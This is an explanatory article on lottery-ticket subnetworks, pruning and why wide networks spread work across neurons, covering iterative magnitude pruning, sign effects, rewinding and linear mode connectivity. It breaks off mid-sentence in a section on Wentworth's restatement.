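# Lottery-ticket subnetworks, and why wide neural networks end up using all their neurons

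## Pruning, spare capacity and what it means for a neuron to be used

Pruning is the removal of weights or neurons from a neural network, usually after training, to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Researchers have pruned networks since the 1980s. Frankle and Carbin (2018) noted in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning can remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy. They hypothesised that a small part of the network, trained alone from its original starting weights, would have done as well as the whole.

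Results like these suggest that trained networks have a great deal of spare capacity. Yet in many wide networks, every neuron ends up contributing to the output, even on tasks that a few neurons could handle. Understanding how both can be true requires knowing how a small network computes and trains.

### A two-layer network

The simplest network that shows the effect has two layers of weights with a layer of hidden neurons between them. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then passes its result on through its outgoing weights, and the network's output is the sum of what all the neurons pass on. Reduced to a single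 input x, the formula that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* is

f(x) = ξ₁·σ(θ₁·x) + ξ₂·σ(θ₂·x) + … + ξ_M·σ(θ_M·x)

where θ₁ stands for the incoming weights of neuron 1, σ for the nonlinear function, ξ₁ for the neuron's outgoing weights, and M for the number of hidden neurons, which is the network's width. (Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum.) Because the output is a plain sum, any rearrangement of the neurons that keeps the total the same leaves the network's answers untouched. Much of what follows depends on this.

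Suppose a network should compute the distance between two numbers. Two hidden neurons are enough. Neuron A has incoming weights 1 and −1, so it computes the first number minus the second. Neuron B has −1 and 1 and computes the reverse. Both have an outgoing weight of 1. Given 7 and 4, A's sum is 3 and B's is −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 3. Given 4 and 7, A outputs 0 and B outputs 3. Suppose we add a neuron C with incoming weights of 0.1 and 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 0.05. On 7 and 4 it contributes 0.055, and the output becomes 3.055. With this third neuron, the network is over-parametrised, meaning it has more neurons or weights than it needs to solve its task.

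Such weights are learned through training, which starts from random values. The randomness matters because neurons that started with the same weights would receive the same correction at every step and remain identical. These corrections come from gradient descent, which moves every weight slightly at each step in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. In practice, each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

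When an input gives a ReLU neuron a negative sum, the neuron outputs zero, and a small change to its weights doesn't alter that, so the input contributes nothing to the neuron's correction. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, describes ReLU as a gate for this reason, since each neuron in effect trains only on the examples that pass its gate. A neuron whose gate lets no example through outputs zero on all of them and gets no correction from the data.

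Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step, whatever the data. If the fraction is one thousandth, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss falls to about 37% of its original size in a thousand steps. A weight therefore stays large only if the gradient keeps moving it away from zero. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

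### Pruning and masks

A mask gives each weight in a network a one if the weight is kept and a zero if it is removed. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask leaves a subnetwork. The network with neurons A, B and C has nine weights, three for each neuron. A mask with ones for the six weights of A and B and zeros for the three of C leaves a subnetwork that outputs exactly 3, the right answer, while the full network outputs 3.055. The most common rule for choosing a mask is to remove the weights closest to zero, which here are the weights of C.

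The pruning rule is applied to each weight separately, so it will not always pick out whole neurons. A neuron with a thousand incoming weights can lose nine hundred and keep working with the rest. When Frankle and Carbin examined a small pruned network, they found that each neuron had kept roughly the same fraction of its incoming connections as its layer had overall, although some neurons kept far more outgoing connections than others. So the finding that a tenth of the weights suffices does not mean that a tenth of the neurons suffices, let alone that nine in ten neurons were idle before pruning.

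### The puzzle

The expectation of idle neurons has a credible source in a conjecture that Frankle and Carbin proposed alongside their hypothesis but had not tested. They suggested that SGD finds and trains a group of weights in a large network that happen to have good starting values. On this view, a large network trains easily because it contains many candidate subnetworks, and training picks out one that works. People can then easily suppose that the rest of the network stays undeveloped.

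Pinson offers a mechanism that would produce such an outcome. A neuron whose random starting weights point in a useful direction grows exponentially faster than one whose weights point elsewhere. As the fast-growing neurons reduce the loss, the corrections shrink for every neuron working on the same part of the task, so the slower ones stay close to where they started. Idleness is not inevitable, though. A more complicated dataset requires more useful directions, so fewer neurons compete for each one, and according to Pinson, this makes the differences in size smaller.

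The conjecture itself may also be wrong. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) accept the evidence that trainable subnetworks exist but deny that this explains why large networks succeed. Subnetworks share neurons and contribute to the same output, so the corrections to one during training depend on what the others are doing. A subnetwork that trains well alone can therefore fail to do so as part of a larger network.

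Other networks appear to use all their neurons. In a 512-neuron network trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face), He and colleagues found a clean periodic pattern in the weights of every neuron. If a small subnetwork is enough, why does training so often spread the work over all the neurons, and why in other cases does it not?

### Used, needed and distinct neurons

Some of the puzzle comes from confusing three properties of a neuron. A neuron is used if its output contributes measurably to the network's answers on some inputs. It is needed if removing it alone makes those answers worse. It is distinct if it does something that no other neuron or combination of other neurons does.

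A network that should answer yes when an image contains a certain mark might have ten hidden neurons with identical incoming weights. Each outputs 1 when the mark is present and 0 when it is absent, each has an outgoing weight of 0.1, and the network answers yes when the total exceeds 0.5. When the mark is present, the total is 1. All ten neurons are used, since each supplies a tenth of that total. Removing any one lowers the total to 0.9, and removing four lowers it to 0.6, but the answer is still yes. Removing a fifth lowers the total to 0.5, and the network misses the mark. The network therefore needs at least six of these neurons, but it doesn't need any particular one, because they all compute the same thing.

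The smallest subnetwork that would suffice here has six neurons if the remaining weights must stay as they are. If they can be adjusted after pruning, one neuron is enough, with its outgoing weight raised from 0.1 to 1. The answer also depends on how we measure performance. Removing one neuron doesn't make the network's yes-or-no answers less accurate, but it slightly worsens the network's performance under a loss function that rewards a total close to 1.

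It is easy to build a group like these ten neurons from an ordinary network. Martinelli and colleagues describe neuron splitting, which duplicates a neuron and divides its outgoing weight between the two copies in any proportion. The copies' outgoing weights add up to the original weight, so the network still computes exactly the same function, even after nine splits have turned one neuron into ten.

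Weight decay need not undo the duplication of ReLU neurons, because ten copies can have the same total penalty as one neuron. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged, so the same contribution can come from different splits of weight between the two sides. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, so that their squares sum to 2. Ten copies can replace it if their incoming and outgoing weights are all about 0.316, so that each contributes a tenth as much. The squares sum to 0.2 for each copy and 2 for all ten, so the usual form of weight decay penalizes both arrangements equally.

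Penalizing the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares would favor the single neuron, giving it a penalty of 2, compared with about 6.3 for the ten copies. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) used this less common penalty for one of their small demonstrations and remarked that the squared version leads to redundant neurons on the same task.

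Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found that neurons in the last hidden layer of a wide image classifier tend to fall into groups that carry the same information, each neuron with a little independent noise. A large enough random selection of these neurons could replace the full layer without retraining. The researchers saw this only when the networks were trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training data. The extra copies still helped, because averaging over them reduced the noise, much as averaging repeated measurements does.

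A duplicate neuron is not always dispensable, however. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish "prunable" neurons, which can be removed without significantly changing the output, from "redundant" ones, whose activity is a weighted sum of the activity of others. They prove with small constructions that a network can have either kind without the other. Suppose two neurons are identical, with outgoing weights of 50.5 and −49.5. Together they act like one neuron with an outgoing weight of 1. Removing either one makes the output wildly wrong, so neither is prunable, although both are redundant. In the opposite construction, a neuron responds to something that no other neuron detects, but its outgoing weight is zero. The network doesn't use it, so it is prunable even though it isn't redundant.

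### Measuring the difference

The most direct check on a neuron is to run the network over a dataset and record when the neuron's output differs from zero. A single input is not enough to judge by. In the network that compares two numbers, every input leaves either A or B silent, yet the network uses both, because A handles the cases where the first number is larger and B handles the rest. In larger networks too, far fewer neurons may be active on one input than are active on at least one input in the dataset. *Supervised Training of Siamese Spiking Neural Networks with Earth Mover's Distance* (2022), which concerns networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, reports that only about 15% of the neurons took part in processing each image, while a negligible number never fired for any image.

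Activity alone doesn't show that a neuron contributes to the output, because a neuron can fire constantly while its outgoing weights are zero. Measuring the size of its weights detects this. Pinson multiplies the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector by the length of its outgoing one. The product suits ReLU neurons because it stays the same when the incoming weights are scaled up and the outgoing weights are scaled down by the same factor. A neuron with a product near zero usually contributes little, but a large product doesn't show that the neuron is needed. For example, the pair with weights of 50.5 and −49.5 would have equally large products even if another neuron were added that could perfectly replace one of them.

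Researchers can check whether a neuron is needed by setting its output to zero, which effectively removes it, and testing the network again. Removing neurons one at a time is not enough, because each neuron in the group of ten can be removed alone without harm, even though the ten cannot all be removed together. Testing every possible group is impractical in a large network, and Casper and colleagues note that finding the largest removable set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. They instead removed random groups of various sizes and counted how many of the network's answers stayed the same.

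To tell whether neurons are distinct, one has to compare them with each other. One can record the activity of every neuron on every input and look for pairs that rise and fall together, or count the patterns of activity left after discarding those that are weighted sums of others. Ten identical neurons would give a count of one. Noise makes exact copies rare, so Casper and colleagues relaxed the count and looked for the main patterns of variation.

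Another approach merges neurons whose weight vectors point in the same direction. Pinson reduced a 250-neuron network to 150 neurons this way and raised the loss by only 0.1%, but the network had been trained from unusually small starting weights. With starting weights of a more conventional size, merging affected the loss more. The number of distinct neurons in a trained network therefore depends on the size of its starting weights as well as on the task.

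### Grokking

Which neurons a network uses can also depend on when in training one looks. In grokking, a network answers its training examples correctly long before it answers new ones correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered and named the effect while training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. When they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took nearly a million. That run used no weight decay, so grokking can occur without it, but in their comparison of training methods, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most alternatives. Pearce and colleagues found grokking to be fragile, since their small network kept memorizing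 with too little weight decay and generalized without any delay with more of it. Where grokking does occur, a network can have perfect training accuracy at two points far apart in training but compute its answers quite differently, so it may not use the same neurons at both.

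## Small image networks: the first winning tickets

People who prune a network usually keep the surviving weights at their trained values. Training the same sparse network from new random weights often gives worse accuracy. So a small network can represent a good solution that gradient descent often fails to find when the network is trained from scratch. Frankle and Carbin suspected that the starting weights were the problem, and they tested this on networks small enough to train thousands of times.

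### The hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin call the small subnetwork in their lottery ticket hypothesis a winning ticket. To state the hypothesis exactly, write θ₀ for the full network's starting weights. Suppose the full network takes j training steps to reach its lowest loss on a validation set (examples held back from training), and then has accuracy a on a separate test set. Applying a mask m to the starting weights gives the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀. Training this subnetwork in the same way, with the removed weights fixed at zero, takes j′ steps and gives accuracy a′. Under the hypothesis, there is a mask for which

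j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ₀|

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ₀| is the number of weights in the full network.

Frankle and Carbin's simplest example was XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. On these inputs XOR equals the distance between the two numbers, so two ReLU neurons like A and B in the earlier example can compute it. Learning it is harder, and only 17.6% of 1,000 two-neuron networks with random starting weights reached zero loss, compared with 92.9% of ten-neuron networks.

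They then trained ten-neuron networks and removed neurons two at a time, choosing those with the smallest incoming and outgoing weights. After each removal, they reset the remaining neurons to their starting weights and trained again. In 79.4% of runs, the ten-neuron network and the last remaining pair both reached zero loss. These pairs had the same architecture as the two-neuron networks that usually failed and differed only in their starting weights.

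### Iterative magnitude pruning

For image networks, Frankle and Carbin removed single weights instead of whole neurons. Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows.

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. In each layer, remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the weights that are left to their saved starting values.
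5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when it is small enough.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so the fraction left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ. That is about 21% after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. The final mask depends on the training in every round, but the ticket's weights start from their values before any training.

The procedure takes a lot of compute, since reducing the network to about 5% of its weights meant training it 14 times. Removing all the weights to be pruned at once, after a single training run, takes much less compute but finds larger tickets. Frankle and Carbin also tried restoring the starting weights only at the end instead of after each round, which gave less accurate tickets at small sizes.

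### Digits and small photographs

The first image task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The network, LeNet-300-100, takes 784 pixel values as input and has hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and ten outputs, one for each digit. It is fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives input from everything in the layer before it, so it has about 266,000 weights.

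In the 2018 version of the experiments, a ticket with 8.5% of the weights learned 38% faster than the full network. Tickets were at least as accurate as the full network down to about 2.8% of the weights, or roughly 7,500, and learned at least as fast down to 1.8%. With tickets found by pruning only once, accuracy had already begun to drop with 15% of the weights left.

The size of the smallest ticket depends on the training method as well as the task. When Frankle and Carbin used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, tickets with as few as about 3.6% of the weights matched the original network's performance. With ordinary SGD and large steps, tickets with less than 1% of the weights still matched it.

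The harder task was classifying CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the image, and the layer applies the same weights, called a filter, at every position. Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 have two, four and six such layers, followed by fully connected ones. The table gives Frankle and Carbin's results from the runs they used to choose the training settings. Accuracy is measured on validation images at the point of lowest validation loss.

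| Network | Weights in full network | Accuracy of full network | Accuracy of ticket | Greatest gain in learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 67.6% | 70.9% with 3% of weights | 4.8 times, with 8.8% of weights |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 74.9% | 78.6% with 5.4% of weights | 4.3 times, with 11.1% of weights |
| Conv-6 | 2.3 million | 79.1% | 81.5% with 9.3% of weights | 2.6 times, with 11.9% of weights |

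The tickets did better than the full networks, which is more than the hypothesis requires. But these were small networks on easy tasks. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) warns that results on MNIST often don't hold in larger settings. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) explains that in larger networks, researchers generally find tickets only by rewinding the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training.

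### The same mask with fresh weights

A winning ticket's success depends on its original starting weights as well as its mask, the pattern of connections left after pruning. Frankle and Carbin tested this by keeping each ticket's mask and drawing new random weights for it. On MNIST, the reinitialized networks fell more than 0.15 percentage points below the full network's accuracy when 31% of the weights were left. With the original starting weights, this didn't happen until 1.5% were left. The reinitialized networks also learned more slowly. Among tickets pruned in a single step, those with a quarter of the weights left learned 2.28 times as fast as networks with the same masks and new random weights.

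A ticket depends on particular connections having particular starting values. When Frankle and Carbin kept the surviving starting values but shuffled their positions within each layer, accuracy began to fall even sooner, with about half of the weights left.

In many layers, the surviving weights started out large, since weights that start near zero often stay there and get pruned. But their initial size alone doesn't seem to explain why they are special. Drawing new values from the surviving weights' own distribution worked little better than using ordinary random weights, and removing the smallest weights before any training worked even worse.

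A mask partly captures which inputs are useful. The digits in MNIST sit in the middle of the image, and Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, found that after they pruned LeNet-300-100 twelvefold, most of the remaining first-layer connections were to the central pixels. This may be why, on MNIST, a ticket's mask with new random weights still beat a random mask with equally many connections. In the convolutional networks, where a filter isn't tied to any one part of the image, Frankle and Carbin found no significant difference between the two masks.

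The advantage of the original weights also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after removing 80% of its convolutional weights. At a low learning rate, the original starting weights gave 92.75% accuracy and fresh ones 92.07%. At a rate ten times higher, the usual choice for such networks, the figures were 93.74% and 93.72%. The original weights therefore helped only at the low rate, where both versions were less accurate. Frankle and Carbin's convolutional tickets also lost their advantage at the highest learning rates they tried.

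### From a hypothesis to a conjecture

These experiments show what a small subnetwork can do when trained alone, but not what it does within the full network. A network with all of its weights trained could spread its computation over all of its neurons and still contain a winning ticket.

Frankle and Carbin also make an untested conjecture that SGD "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized ...". Unlike the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture is about how the full network trains, so it alone gives a reason to expect idle neurons. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an online review of the early research, notes that people often call the conjecture the lottery ticket hypothesis. It also discusses a popular summary in which one "sub-network is reinforced and all other sub-networks are dampened", and concedes that the original experiments don't imply this.

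The XOR results show how hard it is to get from one claim to the other. If we trained five separate two-neuron networks, each with a 17.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 62% of the time. A single network with ten neurons succeeded 92.9% of the time. The conjecture can explain the gap, because ten neurons form 45 overlapping pairs, which gives more than five tickets. But ten neurons trained together can also divide the task in ways that no pair could, which would raise the success rate without any pair being singled out.

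Frankle and Carbin looked at how weights moved while the full MNIST network trained. The weights that later formed the ticket moved further than the others, and more often away from zero. This fits the conjecture, but as they pointed out, a rule that keeps the largest final weights will favor weights that have grown.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues repeated the pruning experiments but froze the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero. Except at very high levels of pruning, the networks did worse. The researchers suspected that training had been moving many of these weights towards zero, and that setting them to zero completed the move. To check, they set to zero only the removed weights that had shrunk in training and froze the others at their starting values. This worked as well as ordinary pruning, and better when few weights were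 left. Moving a weight towards zero can therefore be part of what a network learns, so a small final weight does not imply that training had little effect on it.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) gives the conjecture some support but changes what it would mean for neurons. Bebchuk and Shavit trained small networks, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, to answer yes when all four inputs in at least one of several groups were on. A neuron can detect a group by giving its four inputs positive weights, and one neuron can handle several groups. Bebchuk and Shavit calculated each neuron's effective weights on the original inputs to see which groups it responded to before and after training.

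Some neurons started with nearly the right pattern for a group. Training completed some of these patterns but not others, especially on neurons that were already crowded with several groups. This is a kind of selection among pairings of a neuron with a group. A neuron can fail to develop a detector for one group and still detect another, so this process needn't leave any neuron idle. When Bebchuk and Shavit trained the pruned network from its starting weights, the detector for a group often ended up on a different neuron. In one run, the full network reached 97.8% accuracy and the ticket 96.3%, with groups arranged quite differently across the neurons. Bebchuk and Shavit stress that these are toy networks, and the same may not hold for image classifiers.

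### Few weights, many neurons

Even if training picked out one sparse subnetwork, that subnetwork could include nearly every neuron. Each neuron in the first hidden layer of LeNet-300-100 has 784 incoming weights. After seven rounds of pruning, 21% of these weights remain, or about 165 per neuron on average. After fifteen rounds, the average is still about 28.

Most neurons kept some of their connections. In the 2018 experiments, with 5.5% of the weights left, only a small fraction of the 300 neurons in the first hidden layer had been cut off entirely, compared with nearly a third of the 100 neurons in the second. Each second-layer neuron starts with ten outgoing weights, and at that stage the output layer, which Frankle and Carbin pruned more slowly, retained about a quarter of its weights. If the surviving weights were scattered at random, only about 5% of the neurons would lose all ten,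 so some neurons in the second layer seem to have mattered less than others.

The width of the original network makes little difference to the number of weights a ticket needs. Frankle and Carbin pruned versions of LeNet with hidden layers of several sizes, and all of them fell back to their original accuracy at between 9,000 and 15,000 weights. With the same number of weights, tickets from wider networks were more accurate. They suggested this might be because the wider networks still had more neurons after pruning, which allows sparse arrangements that a narrower network cannot form. If so, the extra neurons helped even though each had few connections.

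These results do not prove that the full network used all of its neurons, because Frankle and Carbin counted connections and did not measure what each neuron contributed to the output.

### Removing whole neurons

Cutting the first layer of LeNet-300-100 to 21% of its weights by removing whole neurons would leave 63 of the 300 neurons, each with all 784 inputs. Removing individual weights instead could keep all 300 neurons, with about 165 inputs each, for the same total number of weights. In early trials on MNIST, Frankle and Carbin found that removing individual weights worked better.

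Comparing neuron pruning with single-weight pruning by the number of weights removed takes some care, because both can disable weights they don't directly remove. Deleting a neuron makes its incoming and outgoing weights useless. When single-weight pruning removes all of a neuron's outgoing weights, any incoming weights that remain no longer affect anything. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) distinguishes the weights that a pruning rule removes from those it disconnects as a side effect. Counting both makes methods that remove larger units look more competitive, especially at high levels of pruning.

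Liu and colleagues removed whole filters, the nearest equivalent to neurons in a convolutional network, from VGG-16 and trained what was left on CIFAR-10. It reached 93.62% accuracy with the original starting weights and 93.60% with fresh random weights. Two deeper networks gave the same result, and the learning rate made no difference with this kind of pruning. They also removed 70% of the filters from the larger VGG-19. Trained from fresh random weights with as much computation as the full network had used, the remaining network reached 93.8%, slightly above the full network's 93.5%.

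These networks had many more filters than the task required, but the ones that survived had no special starting weights. The number of filters each layer kept mattered instead. When Liu and colleagues removed 60% of VGG-16's filters with a method that automatically chooses which ones to cut, several early layers kept all or nearly all of their filters, while one later layer kept about 48 of its 512.

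This seems to conflict with the XOR experiment, in which the surviving pair of neurons succeeded because of its starting weights. The difference is probably due to spare capacity. Computing XOR takes at least two neurons, so both must start with good weights. A pruned VGG-16 still has hundreds of filters, so a poor start for some of them matters much less.

### The signs of the starting weights

Zhou and colleagues also asked which feature of the original weights makes a ticket trainable. They replaced the surviving starting weights in tickets for the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in three ways. They drew new random values, shuffled the old values within each layer, or set every weight in a layer to the same size, with some positive and some negative. All three versions did worse than the original ticket, but all three improved when each new weight was given the sign of the one it replaced.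 The shuffled and constant versions then did about as well as the original, so a ticket's exact starting values hardly mattered as long as each weight kept its original sign.

This helps explain another of Frankle and Carbin's results. They added random noise to a ticket's starting weights and found that moderate noise hardly affected accuracy. Even when the noise had three times the standard deviation of the original weights, the ticket did better than it did with fresh random weights. Noise that strong still flips fewer than half of the signs. A weight that started one and a half standard deviations from zero has about a 31% chance of changing sign.

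In *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding* (2024), Gadhikar and Burkholz show why training can't always correct a wrong sign, using a network with one input x and one ReLU neuron, which outputs a·ReLU(w·x). Its task is to learn ReLU(x), which equals x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. If a and w both start positive, gradient descent succeeds. If w starts negative, the neuron responds only to negative inputs. The correct output for those is zero, so training shrinks the neuron's output, and positive inputs never produce a gradient that could make w positive. If w starts positive and a starts negative, both shrink to zero together. With random signs, the neuron therefore fails three times in four. The proof assumes that the two weights start out equal in size.

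A neuron with more inputs can recover from a negative w. Its gate then depends on all the inputs together, so some examples with a positive x get through even when w is negative, and training on them can make w positive as long as a is positive. Training also shrinks the weights on the irrelevant inputs, so pruning finds the right mask. But iterative magnitude pruning then resets w to its negative starting value, and without the extra inputs, the pruned neuron can't learn the sign that the large network learned.

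Researchers have disagreed about how far the result on signs extends. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) describes a 2020 study by Frankle and others in which signs worked less well alone than together with the sizes of the weights. Oh and colleagues trace the problem to normalization layers, which rescale the activity inside a network. The scaling factors in these layers are almost always positive, so their signs carry little information and their sizes matter more. After changing the training procedure to rely less on these factors, Oh and colleagues could apply a mask and its learned signs to a network with fresh random weights and train it to nearly the accuracy of the full network.

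In a large network, however, the useful signs may not be the ones it started with. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) pruned 90% of the weights of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, while training it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With one pruning method, the sparse network reached 74.7% accuracy. Retraining it with the same mask and learned signs but random sizes gave 74.9%. Keeping the learned sizes but using random signs gave only 70.9%, close to the 70.6% from entirely random weights. About half of the signs had flipped during training, mostly in the first ten passes through the data, so the starting signs matched the final ones about as often as they would by chance.

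## Large image networks: tickets that need some early training

Iterative magnitude pruning works on LeNet-300-100 but fails on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier with only slightly more weights (about 274,000). *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports that when ResNet-20 was pruned to 16.8% of its weights, reset to its starting values and trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 88.5% accuracy, against 91.7% for the full network. The same mask with fresh random weights reached 88.8%, and a randomly chosen mask reached 88.6%, so neither the mask nor the starting weights gave any advantage. The method also failed on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two ImageNet classifiers with more than 25 million weights each.

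Frankle and Carbin had already run into this problem and got around it by lowering the learning rate or by using warmup, which raises the rate slowly over the first part of training. But both changes made the full network less accurate. ResNet-20 reached only 88.8% with the low rate and 89.7% with warmup, so its tickets had a lower accuracy to match.

### Rewinding

In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues fixed the method with one change, which they called rewinding. They trained the full network for k steps before saving a copy of its weights. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values in this copy and trained for the remaining steps.

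The full network trains for T steps, and θₖ denotes its weights after k steps. The revised hypothesis is that, for some k much smaller than T, there is a sparse mask m such that the subnetwork m ⊙ θₖ, trained for at most T − k more steps, matches the full network's accuracy. The original hypothesis is the case k = 0.

When rewound to only step 500 for ResNet-20 and step 100 for VGG-19, the subnetworks were more accurate than the full networks. Frankle and colleagues rewound ResNet-50 to epoch 6 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and could remove 80% of its weights without losing accuracy on ImageNet. In many cases accuracy fell again at the latest rewinding points, probably because too few steps remained for the subnetwork to recover from pruning.

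They suspected that the original method failed because of the randomness in SGD. To check, they trained each subnetwork twice, with the training examples in a different order each time, and measured the distance between the two sets of final weights. For LeNet, two copies of a winning ticket ended up 2.8 times closer together than two copies of a random subnetwork of the same size. For ResNet-20 with its usual learning rate, where the method fails, two copies of the pruned subnetwork ended up as far apart as two copies of a random one.

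### Two copies and a straight line

Distance between weights is a crude measure, because two networks can have quite different weights and still compute almost the same function. Frankle and colleagues therefore developed a test based on error.

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random order of examples and its own random distortions of the images. Call the final weights W₁ and W₂.
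3. Build networks along the straight line between them, with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for values of α from 0 to 1, and measure the error E of each.
4. Subtract the average error of the two trained copies from the highest error on the line.

The result is the network's instability at step k:

instability = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂))

where the maximum is over α. They called a network stable if its instability was below two percentage points. Two solutions joined by a straight line without a rise in error have what the researchers call linear mode connectivity, a mode being a low-error solution.

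The two-neuron network that computes the distance between two numbers shows how a barrier can arise. Suppose that in one copy the first neuron becomes A, with incoming weights 1 and −1, and the second becomes B, with −1 and 1, while in the other copy the roles are swapped. Both copies compute the distance exactly, but halfway between them every incoming weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. A curved path of low error may still exist, and earlier researchers had found such paths between independently trained image networks. Requiring low error along a straight line is a stricter test, and passing it suggests that each neuron has much the same role in both copies.

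Of the full networks, only LeNet was stable at the start. For the others, error rose to the level of random guessing halfway between the two copies. They all became stable early in training, and the pruned subnetworks did so at least as early. The table shows when each became stable and how much accuracy the subnetworks lost when Frankle and colleagues reset them to their starting weights.

| Network and dataset | Weights left in subnetwork | Full network stable from | Subnetwork stable from | Accuracy lost by resetting to the start |
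|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 3.5% | start | start | 0.1 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | step 2,000 (3%) | step 500 (0.8%) | 3.2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) | 2.8 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30% | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) | 2.4 points |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 30% | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) | 2.4 points |

Frankle and colleagues got nearly the same results for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 when they trained every copy for the full number of steps, however late they made it. For these networks, this rules out the possibility that later copies are more stable only because they have less time to drift apart.

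At these sparsities, a subnetwork reached full accuracy only if it was stable. LeNet's subnetwork was stable and accurate from the start, and so were the subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 when trained with a low learning rate or warmup. The other subnetworks became accurate at roughly the rewinding point where they became stable. But stability alone isn't enough, since random subnetworks of LeNet were almost stable and still less accurate than the full network.

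The link also depends on how much of the network is left. ResNet-20 with more than 80% of its weights can match the full network even if the removed weights were chosen at random. Between 80% and 13.4%, only the subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning can match it, and below 13.4% they can't either. For VGG-16, which has far more spare capacity on the same images, the limits are 16.8% and 1.2%.

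These are again counts of weights. A filter in one of VGG-16's widest layers can have 4,608 incoming weights, so if pruning kept 1.5% of the weights in every filter, this one would still have about 69. In practice, pruning removes a larger share of weights from some layers than from others, but even this extreme subnetwork could still have most of its filters.

### Whether the ticket was there at the start

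A rewound subnetwork no longer has random weights, so Frankle and colleagues stopped calling such subnetworks winning tickets and called them "matching" instead. Five epochs are a small part of ResNet-50's training, but they cover more than six million images. For the large networks, the experiments support only the weaker claim that a trainable sparse subnetwork exists soon after training starts.

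The method may still have missed a ticket that was there at the start. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) made training stable from the first step by using larger batches, which average out more of the randomness. ResNet-20's original starting weights were no better than fresh ones with the usual 128 examples per batch, but they were better with 1,024 or more, and the researchers then found tickets without any rewinding. They concluded that failing to find a ticket doesn't prove there is none.

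The evidence for ImageNet is limited. Maene and colleagues lacked the resources to run the full experiment on ResNet-50, so they instead cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value. The subnetwork's shortfall in accuracy shrank only from 2.4 to 2.0 points, while the full network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.1%. Even on CIFAR-10, their large-batch tickets were less accurate than rewound ones.

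### Wentworth's restatement

*Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong by John Wentworth (johnswentworth), proposed keeping the idea of a lottery but changing what counts as a ticket. Wentworth was responding to the popular summary in which training reinforces one subnetwork and dampens the others. That would require useful parts to exist before training, and Wentworth found it implausible that a random network has a neuron that reliably detects dogs. There are far too many possible functions for a network of any realistic size to contain most of them. Simple detectors, such as those for edges, are more plausible.

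The restatement starts from research on very wide networks, whose weights each move only slightly during training. If the starting weights θ₀ change by a small amount Δθ, the network's output on an input x is approximately

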